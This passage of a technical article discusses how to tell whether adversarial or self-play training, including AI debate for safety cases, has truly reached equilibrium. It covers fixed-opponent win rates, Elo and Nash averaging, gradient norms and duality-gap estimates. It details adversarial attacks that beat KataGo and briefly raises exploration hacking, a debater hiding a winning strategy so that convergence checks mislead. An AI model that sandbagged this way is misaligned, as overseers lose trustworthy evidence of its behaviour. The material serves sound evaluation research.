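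The worst score against any opponent in the pool gives the tightest lower bound on exploitability, because it can never be higher than the average score. But it covers only the opponents in the pool. Always-rock scores the same as the even mix on this measure because the pool contains no paper player.

The meaning of a win rate also depends on whether the opponent is held out, meaning the learner never trained against it. If a learner trains only against an opponent that always plays rock, it will win every game by playing paper, then lose every game to a held-out opponent that always plays scissors. The wins show that it learned to beat its training opponent, but the losses show that this skill did not carry over.

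Even an opponent that never appears in training is no longer held out if a developer uses the score against it to choose between checkpoints or training settings, because the chosen model will partly fit that opponent. An opponent from another run of the same training recipe may also be too similar to be a useful test.

### Why Elo cannot represent a cycle

Developers often summarise results against a pool as an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. Each player has one number, and the predicted probability that player i beats player j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

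$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

A 400-point rating lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. After each match, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more when the result is unexpected.

Taking the logarithm of the predicted odds gives $(r_i - r_j)/400$. Around any loop of three players, these logarithms cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

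Elo ratings cannot describe a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because A would have to be rated above B, B above C and C above A. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock, although paper always wins.

Real programs show the same problem. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and one called Zen. Three of them formed a cycle:

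| Pairing | Measured win rate of the first | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network v. AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo with policy network v. Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen v. AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When the researchers added two numbers per program to describe the cyclic part of its results, the model predicted the right favourite in all three.

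Elo ratings also depend on who is in the pool, because each rating is fitted so that the player's predicted number of wins across all opponents equals its actual number. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99 per cent of games, so all three should have the same rating. If the developer adds a second copy of C, B has two opponents it beats and A has two it loses to. With equal numbers of games per pairing, B's fitted rating ends up about 180 points above A's. Elo then predicts that B beats A in 74 per cent of games, but B actually wins only 1 per cent. A developer who uses Elo to decide which model to keep could choose the wrong one because of a duplicate.

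Their remedy, Nash averaging, scores each player against the Nash mixture of the pool instead of the plain average. If there are several, it uses the most evenly spread one. In the example, A and B each get a third of the weight, and the two copies of C share the remaining third. Every player then has an even score, whether or not the copy is included.

Nash averaging can also change the conclusion drawn from real data. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published scores for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games, and the human tied with the best programs. They argue that the usual averages favour programs because the set has too many games that programs are good at.

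Nash averaging's weights can jump after a tiny change in the results. For example, two agents that tie each get half the weight, but if one gains the slightest edge, it gets all of it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the score may rest on only a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and that the developer has no way to give important tasks more weight. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), some extensions of the method beyond two-player zero-sum games also lose its protection against duplicates. This matters for prover-verifier training, where the players' interests partly coincide. Like any weighting method, Nash averaging also can't make up for an opponent that is missing from the pool.

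### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, had an outstanding record against fixed opponents. After 513 GPU-days of training (days on one Nvidia V100 chip), it beat ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. By 2022, KataGo's training had used more than 15,000 GPU-days. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

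"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes exploiters, called adversaries, trained to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. An adversary learns only from its own moves, because it is meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It starts with random weights and would lose almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it first plays an early checkpoint. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later checkpoints, and then to versions that search more. This gives it early wins, which the exploiter in Timbers and colleagues' chess experiment never had.

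The first adversary trained for 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. It exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too early, a weakness Timbers and colleagues had also found in AlphaZero. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

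Training a new adversary against the patched version took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search and 95.7 per cent at 4,096 visits. It also beat the unpatched program in 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and in 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

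The new strategy is called the cyclic attack, after the shape of the stones. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a group that KataGo surrounds, then encircles KataGo's ring and captures it. The network usually estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before it.

KataGo beats the best professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and most amateurs beat the adversary. A developer who chose reference opponents for their strength would therefore not have included the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture, in which play grows more transitive as skill rises, would also suggest that such cycles are rare near KataGo's level. Wang and colleagues treat the cycle as evidence that the adversary had found a specific weakness in KataGo, and not just a way to train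 a strong player with less compute.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use the attack himself by studying the adversary's game records, and won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat almost anyone. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received two extra stones when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. Even then, he could not say with confidence that he would beat it consistently on those terms. The two results involved different versions of KataGo, but they show that a match against a strong player reveals little about the worst case.

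### Defences that worked only against old attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. The network was still vulnerable, although its win rate against that fixed opponent would have made the defence look complete. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47 per cent of 400 games with KataGo using 4,096 visits.

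Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences in the same way. They took later KataGo networks with more training on cyclic positions, trained their own version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network. New or further-trained adversaries beat all three:

| Frozen program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the program's |
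|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic variant | 512 | 81% | 5% |
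| Vision transformer | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The share for the original adversary is 10 per cent here rather than 14 because Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The transformer's figure is large because training the transformer took only 563 GPU-days. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating board positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. This attack does not involve rings, so training on cyclic positions did not protect against it.

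Each round of the nine-round experiment first trained the program against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved program. The latest adversary was the program's opponent in 18 per cent of its training games. With at least 16 visits, each version of the program usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The final version still lost to the ninth adversary and to a new one that had never played the intermediate versions.

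In some rounds, the defender looked more robust than it was. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their targets, but the ninth adversary beat every program in the series, even when the programs used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defender's win rate had risen because those earlier adversaries got stuck in local minima.

Attacks on the defended programs generally needed more compute for the same win rate, and the new cyclic variant that won 81 per cent at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, but they could not defend against the next one. They suggest that self-play against an identical opponent may discourage exploration and leave a program at a local equilibrium.

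Ju and colleagues found that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers cut the original adversary's probability of success from 70 to 24 per cent, in 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. This is progress against an old attack, but it may not hold against a stronger one. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary, then lost 78 per cent to one trained further.

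The same pattern appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent, but a new attacker trained from scratch found a different weakness.

### Why a fall is informative

Fixed opponents are still useful, partly because testing against them takes little compute. Playing 100 checkpoints against five fixed opponents takes 500 pairings and no extra training, while a full cross-play matrix takes 4,950 pairings. By comparison, the new cyclic variant alone took about 1,400 GPU-days to train.

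Win rates against fixed opponents can also reveal forgetting. After nine rounds of adversarial training, Tseng and colleagues' program lost 66 per cent of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from, with both at 4,096 visits. The program had beaten the old adversaries but had become worse at ordinary play. Its 34 per cent win rate also proves, without the need for a new exploiter, that it was exploitable by at least 16 percentage points.

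A learner's win rate against a fixed opponent can fall while the learner improves. If a learner moves from always-paper to the even mix, its win rate against always-rock falls from 100 to 50 per cent, while its exploitability falls from 50 points to 0. A fall is a reason to find out what changed, but in a symmetric game only a win rate below 50 per cent proves a weakness.

A well-chosen fixed opponent can also distinguish runs that look identical in self-play. In the invented game where the longer argument wins, the converged, drifting and stalled pairs all scored 50 per cent. Against a fixed debater that always writes 500 words, the converged debaters win every time and the stalled ones, at 300 words, always lose. The drifting ones lose through round 8, draw in round 9 and win from round 10. A 200-word opponent would not distinguish the converged run from the stalled one, because both would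 win every match.

### Choosing the pool

The developer should choose the opponents before training begins. In the rock-paper-scissors loop, the learner's win rate rises at every stage against two of the three pure moves and falls against the third, so someone who chose the opponent afterwards could find a rising curve for any stage of the cycle. The opponents' settings, such as search budget or sampling temperature, also need to stay fixed, as does the judge in a debate. Otherwise a change in the score may not come from the learner.

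The pool should include opponents of several strengths, so that the measure stays useful after the learner has beaten the weakest. Variety in style matters at least as much, and the Go adversaries show that an opponent that is weak overall can be the most revealing. Good candidates include models from other training runs, exploiters trained against earlier models, and people. If every checkpoint scores about the same against two opponents, the two are probably near-duplicates, and the developer should count them as one in the average.

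The learner should never train against these opponents or on records of their games. A developer who wants to train against one of them, as KataGo's developer did with attack positions, should move it to a separate list of seen opponents and find a new held-out one. The two lists need separate scores because improvement against seen opponents may not carry over to held-out ones.

Finally, the developer should report the worst result and name the opponent, alongside the average and its weights. As with the lowest entry in a cross-play row, the developer should replay the worst pairing in new games before reporting it.

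## Gradient norms as a sign of equilibrium

Unlike exploiters and test matches, gradient norms cost a developer almost nothing to log, because training already computes the gradients. If players A and B have weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and expected payoffs $u_A$ and $u_B$, the game gradient G is the list of each player's gradient of its own payoff, and its norm is its length:

$$G = (\nabla_{\theta_A} u_A,\ \nabla_{\theta_B} u_B), \qquad \|G\| = \sqrt{\|\nabla_{\theta_A} u_A\|^2 + \|\nabla_{\theta_B} u_B\|^2}.$$

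In the game f = xy, the gradient norm is $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, which is the distance from the equilibrium. It therefore rises at every step as the players spiral outward, even though the smoothed score doesn't show the spiral.

A point where the norm is zero is a stationary point. If the payoffs are smooth and the players can move their weights in any direction, every local equilibrium is a stationary point, because a player with a nonzero gradient could gain by taking a small step. A true norm above zero therefore means that the players are not exactly at an equilibrium, but its size is hard to interpret. If a developer stores a weight x as 10w, the gradient with respect to w is ten times the gradient with respect to x, although the game has not changed, so no single threshold can mean "converged" for every model.

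### Zero gradient without an equilibrium

For f = −x² + y², with x minimising and y maximising as before, the slopes are −2x and 2y, so the gradient norm is zero at the origin. Yet the origin is the worst point for both players, since any move by either one improves its own score. If x moves to 10, for example, f falls by 100.

Training rarely stays at such a point. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies both coordinates by 1.2, so a player that starts 0.001 away from the origin is about 1 away after 38 steps. A developer can detect this case by continuing to train and checking whether the norm stays small.

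Rock-paper-scissors has a more troublesome case. Suppose each player's policy is a softmax, which turns one adjustable number per move into probabilities, and both players choose rock with probability 0.99 and paper and scissors with probability 0.005 each. Rock then averages 0 against the opponent, paper 0.985 and scissors −0.985. The gradient for each move is its probability times its advantage over the policy's average payoff, which is 0 here:

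- rock: 0.99 × 0 = 0
- paper: 0.005 × 0.985 ≈ 0.0049
- scissors: 0.005 × (−0.985) ≈ −0.0049

When both players almost always choose rock, each player's gradient norm is about 0.007, but switching to paper would gain 0.985. If both choose rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, the norm is about 0.088 and the possible gain is 0.25. The nearly pure policy is almost four times as exploitable, but its gradient norm is about 13 times smaller.

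The norm is small because a policy learns little about moves it rarely makes. Even against a frozen opponent, a player with a step size of 0.1 would need more than 1,000 steps to raise paper's probability from 0.005 to 0.5. The same problem could affect a debater that almost never tries a winning argument, whether through bad luck or exploration hacking. Its gradient would be close to zero, as it would be at an equilibrium.

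### What second derivatives add

The gradient gives the direction in which each player is moving, but not whether that movement leads towards the stationary point. For that, a developer needs the game Jacobian, a table of how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. Its eigenvalues describe the motion near a stationary point. If the gradients are those of the players' losses, a positive real part means attraction, a negative one means repulsion, and an imaginary part means rotation. Four games with a stationary point at the origin show the possibilities:

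| f(x, y) | Eigenvalues | Movement with very small steps |
|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | 2 and 2 | Straight in |
| 0.1x² + xy − 0.1y² | 0.2 ± i | Spirals in, 72% closer after each turn |
| xy | ± i | Circles |
| −x² + y² | −2 and −2 | Straight out |

Larger steps can undo the attraction. In the second game, simultaneous updates spiral outwards if the step size is above about 0.38.

A stationary point can also attract both players without being an equilibrium. Take

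$$f = -\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 2xy - \tfrac{3}{2}y^2,$$

whose eigenvalues at the origin are both 1. If y stays at 0, the minimising player gains by moving x to 1, which lowers f to −0.5. But y then does best by moving to 2/3, which raises f to about 0.17, so the minimiser ends up worse off than at the origin. The origin is not a Nash equilibrium. It is the Stackelberg equilibrium with x as leader, so in a game where a verifier should lead, a point that fails the Nash test may still be the right one.

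To distinguish these cases, a developer also needs each player's Hessian, the table of second derivatives of its loss with respect to its own weights. A negative eigenvalue means that the player could lower its loss by changing only its own weights. Computing the full table is impractical for large models, since for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Some methods find only the largest eigenvalues, but they can miss a small negative one.

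### Path angles and what they showed in GANs

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed a cheaper test for rotation that needs only gradients. They draw a straight line from weights ω early in training to weights ω′ late in training. At points along the line, and a little beyond its end, they calculate the path angle, which is the cosine of the angle between the line and the game gradient v:

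$$c(\alpha) = \frac{\langle \omega' - \omega,\ v_\alpha\rangle}{\|\omega' - \omega\|\,\|v_\alpha\|}, \qquad v_\alpha = v\big(\alpha\omega' + (1-\alpha)\omega\big).$$

If the players are moving straight towards a stationary point, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line is close to 1 in absolute value and switches sign as the line passes the point. If they are circling the point, the gradient is at right angles to the line and the cosine is near 0 along most of it. Near the end the cosine rises in a bump, because the line slightly misses the centre and briefly runs along one of the small circles around it. A mixture of the two motions produces both a bump and a sign switch.

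Berard and colleagues trained GANs with two common objectives on three datasets: a mixture of two bell curves, handwritten digits and small photographs. They first checked that the gradient norm was small at the end point, calculating it for both players together because one player's gradient can be close to zero while the other player is still changing. The path angle had a bump in every case and the Jacobian had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, so rotation also occurs outside toy games.

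Most of the end points were stable stationary points, but the Hessians showed that the generator, the network that produces the images, was never at a minimum of its own loss. These points were not local Nash equilibria, because the generator could have lowered its loss by changing its parameters while the other network stayed fixed. The GANs still produced good images, which led the researchers to question whether GAN training needs to reach a Nash equilibrium. That conclusion is hard to apply to debate. A GAN developer can judge the images directly, whereas the safety case of Buhl and colleagues relies on the equilibrium to support the claim that the answers are accurate.

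### Training that settles where the norm is not zero

Some runs settle into a pattern that contains no stationary point. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) proves that, with suitably shrinking step sizes, a large family of training methods follows the same underlying motion in the long run. The family includes simultaneous and alternating gradient steps and several methods designed to stop the circling in f = xy. If the motion has an attracting cycle and training starts close enough to it, these methods very probably end up on that cycle.

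One of their examples adds a small term to the familiar game:

$$f = xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}y^4\right), \qquad \varepsilon > 0.$$

On average over each turn, the extra term pushes the players outwards when they are close to the origin and inwards when they are far away. The two effects balance near a circle of radius $\sqrt{4/3}$, or about 1.15. For small ε, the norm on this cycle stays close to 1.15 forever. A plot of the norm would be flat, as in a run that has levelled off, and only its height would indicate that the players were still circling.

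In another example, a good solution attracts players that start very close to it, but a repelling cycle surrounds it. Training that starts outside this cycle is very unlikely to reach the solution.

When Hsieh and colleagues averaged the weights over a whole run, the average settled at a point where the gradient was not zero. Weights that have stopped moving are therefore not a substitute for a small gradient norm. Adam, the most widely used optimiser for neural networks, failed on both examples. The researchers leave open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training.

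### The noise floor in language models

With language models, even the norm itself is hard to measure. Training usually estimates the gradient from a sample of the model's outputs, a method called policy gradient. Write g for the true gradient, V for the total variance of the estimate from one sample, and $\hat g_B$ for the average over B independent samples. The estimate is g plus random noise, and the cross term averages to zero, so

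$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \frac{V}{B}.$$

The second term is a noise floor, which remains even if the true gradient is zero. With an invented variance of 4, the logged norms would typically be:

| True norm | Logged, 128 samples | Logged, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

With 128 samples, a true gradient norm of 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero in the log. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the logged norm as an indirect measure of noise, because the norm should fall as the batch grows if noise dominates.

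The noise floor also depends on the policy, so the gradient norm can be larger at the equilibrium than far from it. In rock-paper-scissors with 128 games per update, a player at the equilibrium, an even mix of the three moves, would have a norm of about 0.059, all of it noise. A player that chooses rock 99% of the time would have a norm of only about 0.014 because its samples hardly vary, even though it would lose almost every game to paper.

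Longer transcripts can raise the noise floor. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) shows that if the reward for a whole episode lies between 0 and 1, the gradient's variance is at most proportional to the number of actions in the episode. If a debate's noise grows at that rate, a debate three times as long needs three times the batch for the same floor. Samples that share a prompt also reduce the noise less than independent samples do. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared one response to each of B prompts with eight responses to each of B/8 prompts, and found that the gradient was consistently noisier with eight responses per prompt.

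A developer can subtract the noise. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) points out that when several devices each process part of a batch, the norms before and after averaging between devices cost almost nothing to record. If each device handles b samples out of B, the equation above gives

$$\|g\|^2 \approx \frac{B\,\|\hat g_B\|^2 - b\,\|\hat g_b\|^2}{B - b}.$$

Suppose the squared gradient norm averages 0.29 on single devices with 16 samples each and 0.07125 on the full batch of 128. The true squared norm is about (9.12 − 4.64)/112 = 0.04, which gives a true norm of about 0.2. When the true norm is near zero, a single estimate can easily be negative, so these figures need averaging over many steps.

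*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the noise more directly on a small language model. It fixes a batch of 64 mathematics problems, forms 64 gradient estimates from different subsets of the model's answers, and compares their spread with the size of their average. Because the problems are fixed, this measurement excludes the noise that comes from choosing them.

### Optimisers, penalties and cancelling gradients

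Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 therefore moves about as far as one with a steady gradient of 1, so the players can keep moving at nearly full speed while the gradient norm is tiny. Many developers also clip gradients, scaling down any whose norm exceeds a set limit, so the norm should be measured before clipping.

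With a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from a reference model, the total gradient can be zero even though the model could still win more often. Suppose Bob has two lines of criticism, one of which wins 20 percentage points more often, and the reference model uses each half the time. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the total gradient is zero when Bob uses the better line 73 per cent of the time, although always using it would raise his win rate by another 5.4 points. The gradients of the reward and the penalty cancel at that point, so a developer should log them separately.

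Implementation choices can also make the gradient norm zero. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses self-play with GRPO, a method that compares each output's reward with the average of its group. If the same output plays both sides of a zero-sum game and both rewards are in one group, it receives r in one role and −r in the other. The group average is zero, so the two updates cancel whatever the model wrote, leaving only the KL penalty's pull towards the reference model. The part of the gradient that comes from the game's rewards is then always zero, so its norm gives no information about equilibrium.

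The debates of Kenton and colleagues avoid this exact cancellation because Alice and Bob write different texts. But the two roles share one model, so a norm for the whole batch measures the combined update, which can be small when Alice's and Bob's gradients point in opposite directions. The developer needs to compute a separate gradient norm for each role.

### Norms logged in multi-agent training

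At least two recent projects have published gradient norms from multi-agent training of language models. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. Its method subtracts each role's average reward in each game before computing the update. Without this correction, the gradient norm spiked erratically and fell to nearly zero after about step 200. The model had stopped reasoning and output only its moves, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35 to 12 per cent. With the correction, the norm stayed around 0.1 and performance kept improving.

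A developer who took a vanishing gradient norm as a sign of convergence would have chosen the collapsed model. Liu and colleagues interpret the collapse as convergence to a degenerate policy, like that of the rock-paper-scissors players who almost always choose rock. Each update used 128 samples, so the healthy run's steady norm of 0.1 may be partly noise.

In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) logged the gradient norm of each of three agents that cooperated to answer questions by searching for information. This was not adversarial training, because the agents shared one reward. The norms spiked often, most of all for the search agent, and the researchers traced the spikes to how rewards were scaled. Suppose 90 per cent of attempts at a question succeed, but failed attempts call the search agent so often that they produce half of its outputs. Scaling the search agent's rewards by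 the average and spread across all attempts then makes its expected squared gradient about 4.6 times larger than scaling them by the average and spread across its own outputs. When Feng and colleagues scaled each agent's rewards separately, the norms became much smoother.

Both projects used gradient norms to diagnose unstable training, which the norms do better than test for equilibrium. A sudden spike is a reason to check how the rewards are scaled. If the norm falls towards zero, sampling the model's outputs can show whether it still tries different strategies.

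## The duality gap and its estimates

A gradient norm can be close to zero even when a player could gain a lot by changing strategy. The duality gap measures that gain directly. Suppose x minimises f(x, y) and y maximises it. The gap is the best value the maximiser could reach against the current x, minus the best value the minimiser could reach against the current y:

$$\text{DG}(x, y) = \max_{y'} f(x, y') - \min_{x'} f(x', y).$$

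Subtracting f(x, y) from the first term and adding it back to the second splits the gap into what each player could gain:

$$\text{DG}(x, y) = \big[\max_{y'} f(x, y') - f(x, y)\big] + \big[f(x, y) - \min_{x'} f(x', y)\big].$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, the duality gap equals NashConv, so it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

In the game f = xy, the minimiser chooses x and the maximiser chooses y, each between −1 and 1. At x = 0.3 and y = 0.4, f is 0.12. The maximiser's best reply is y = 1, which raises f to 0.3, and the minimiser's is x = −1, which lowers f to −0.4. The duality gap is the difference between these two values, 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7. The maximiser could gain 0.18 of this and the minimiser 0.52. At any point in this game the gap is |x| + |y|, which is at least the distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0), so it grows as the players spiral outwards, as the gradient norm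 does.

Unlike regret, the gap can also distinguish a run that cycles from one that settles. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) adds up the gaps of all the strategy pairs played during learning. If this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average gap of the strategies played shrinks to zero. In the rock-paper-scissors loop, each player could gain 1 in every round, so the gap is always 2. The total reaches 200 after 100 rounds and keeps growing at the same rate.

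### The gap in GAN training

Researchers first used the gap to monitor neural networks in GANs, where the generator produces images or other data and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed it as a replacement for the two networks' loss curves. In their version of the game, the discriminator D maximises and the generator minimises

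$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log D] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log(1 - D)].$$

They proved that the gap is at least the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the real and generated data. This divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, if they do not overlap at all. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix the generator, and let p and q be the probabilities of an example under the real and generated data. The best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), which brings M to −log 2 + JSD.
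2. Fix the discriminator instead. The generator could copy the real data exactly, and M would then be at most −log 2, because D(1 − D) is never more than 1/4. The generator's best reply is at least this good.
3. Subtracting the second value from the first leaves at least the JSD.

If a generator draws one of ten equally common digits perfectly and never draws the others, the JSD is about 0.53, so the duality gap is at least 0.53 whatever the discriminator does. The proof assumes that both networks could represent any function. If each search for a best reply falls short of the optimum by up to ε, the estimated gap is only guaranteed to be at least the JSD minus 2ε.

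The exact gap is out of reach for neural networks, so Grnarova and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Copy both networks.
2. Train the copied discriminator for k gradient steps against the frozen generator, and record the resulting value of M.
3. Train the copied generator for k steps against the frozen discriminator, and record that value too.
4. Subtract the second value from the first.

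They use separate data for training the GAN, training the copies and calculating the final scores, so that memorising examples doesn't improve the copies' scores. For their debate safety case, Buhl and colleagues suggest one half of this procedure, which is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further.

In the xy game at x = 0.3, y = 0.4, three steps of size 0.1 move the copied maximiser from 0.4 to 0.49, which gives f = 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147. They move the copied minimiser from 0.3 to 0.18, which gives 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072. The estimate is 0.075, although the true gap is 0.7. More steps bring it closer:

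| Steps of size 0.1 | Estimated gap | Share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.075 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 36% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 71% |
| 33 | 0.70 | 100% |

The copies are exploiters that start from the current opponent's weights, so the estimate is a lower bound, like any exploiter's score. Until a copy reaches the edge of its range, the estimate in this game is exactly the number of steps times the step size times the squared gradient norm. This holds approximately in any smooth game when the steps are few and small, so a developer who trains the copies only briefly learns little more than they would from the gradient norm.

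### What the estimate showed

Grnarova and colleagues trained small GANs on clusters of points arranged in a ring, a spiral or a grid, with one stable and one unstable run for each:

| Dataset | Run | Final estimated gap | Clusters the generator covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Stable | 0.04 | 8 of 8 |
| Ring | Unstable | 13 | 2 of 8 |
| Spiral | Stable | 0.14 | 20 of 20 |
| Spiral | Unstable | 1.22 | 1 of 20 |
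| Grid | Stable | 0.03 | 25 of 25 |
| Grid | Unstable | 12.09 | 3 of 25 |

The gap separates good runs from bad ones here, but it does not show which network is at fault. The value of the game is −log 2, so the generator's exploitability is the JSD, which cannot exceed 0.69 (or 1.39 if the objective leaves out the factors of ½). Almost all of the gap of 13 must therefore come from the discriminator, which some other generator could fool badly. Grnarova and colleagues also report the first term of the gap alone as a score for the generator. A developer of a debate system could likewise report each player's term separately.

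In another run, the gap fell and stayed low until about step 40,000, then rose as the generator collapsed. A developer watching it would have known to stop earlier. When a GAN trained on handwritten digits settled into drawing only one digit, the gap was flat but well above zero, so its size matters as well as its trend. The gap also indicated a good point to stop training SeqGAN, which generates text.

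On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the gap ranked four GAN variants in the same order as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score that compares real and generated images using a pretrained classifier. The gap took 27 seconds to compute, compared with 120 for FID. The correlation between the two measures was at least 0.87 for three of the variants but only 0.32 for the one without regularisation. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that in that variant the discriminator was getting worse while the generator improved.

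They also varied the number of training steps for the copies from 500 to 2,000, on five GANs with different learning rates. The ranking of the five was the same at every setting. For the worst GAN, the estimate rose from 10.84 to 13.7 and had not levelled off, so estimates are comparable only at equal step counts. Another version trained no copies and used the worst opponent from ten saved snapshots. It worked better when the snapshots came from both before and after the point under test, which is possible only once training has continued past that point.

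### When the copies cannot move

Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, found a flaw in this procedure. If training has settled at a stationary point, both gradients are zero, so copies that start there never move. The estimate is then zero whether or not the point is an equilibrium.

In the game f = −x² + y², with both players limited to the range from −1 to 1, the origin has a true gap of 2, because either player could gain 1 by moving to an edge. The estimate there is 0 for any number of steps, because the gradient is zero at the origin. Sidheekh and colleagues address this by adding a small random change to each copy's weights before training it. If the copies start 0.01 away from the origin and take steps of size 0.1, they reach the edge after 26 steps, and the estimate is then exactly 2.

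Their own toy example uses a more complicated function, which x maximises and y minimises:

$$f = e^{-0.01(x^2+y^2)}\big[(0.3x^2 + y)^2 + (x + 0.5y^2)^2\big].$$

At the origin, where y is at a minimum but x is not at a maximum, the plain estimate was 0.00 and the perturbed estimate was 49.2. The perturbed estimate correctly rules out the origin as an equilibrium, but it is less than a tenth of the true gap. With y = 0, the best reply is x ≈ ±14, which brings f to about 515.

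They also tested a point that they treat as a Nash equilibrium, at roughly x = −12.4 and y = −8.8, where the two estimates were only 0.001 and 0.002. But f falls towards 0 as y becomes very large, so the minimiser could lower it from about 207 to almost 0, and the point is at best a local equilibrium. A small perturbation lets the copies escape from an unstable point, but not from a local optimum when a better one is further away. In the debate example where Bob gets stuck pointing out small slips, both estimates would therefore miss the 20 percentage points he could gain by recomputing every answer.

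Perturbation doesn't help much with rarely tried strategies either. When both rock-paper-scissors players choose rock 99 per cent of the time, the true gap is 1.97, but the estimate after 400 steps of size 0.1 would be about 0.004, because each copy still plays paper less than 1 per cent of the time. Small changes to the weights would barely alter the estimate.

Sidheekh and colleagues then trained GANs on the same kinds of point clusters and on four image datasets. By changing the learning rates and how often they updated each network, they made some runs converge, some collapse and some diverge. The plain estimate ended near zero in almost all runs, including the failed ones. The perturbed estimate was near zero for the converged runs and clearly positive for the others. These results are consistent with the large plain estimates that Grnarova and colleagues found in unstable runs, where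 the copies could evidently still improve.

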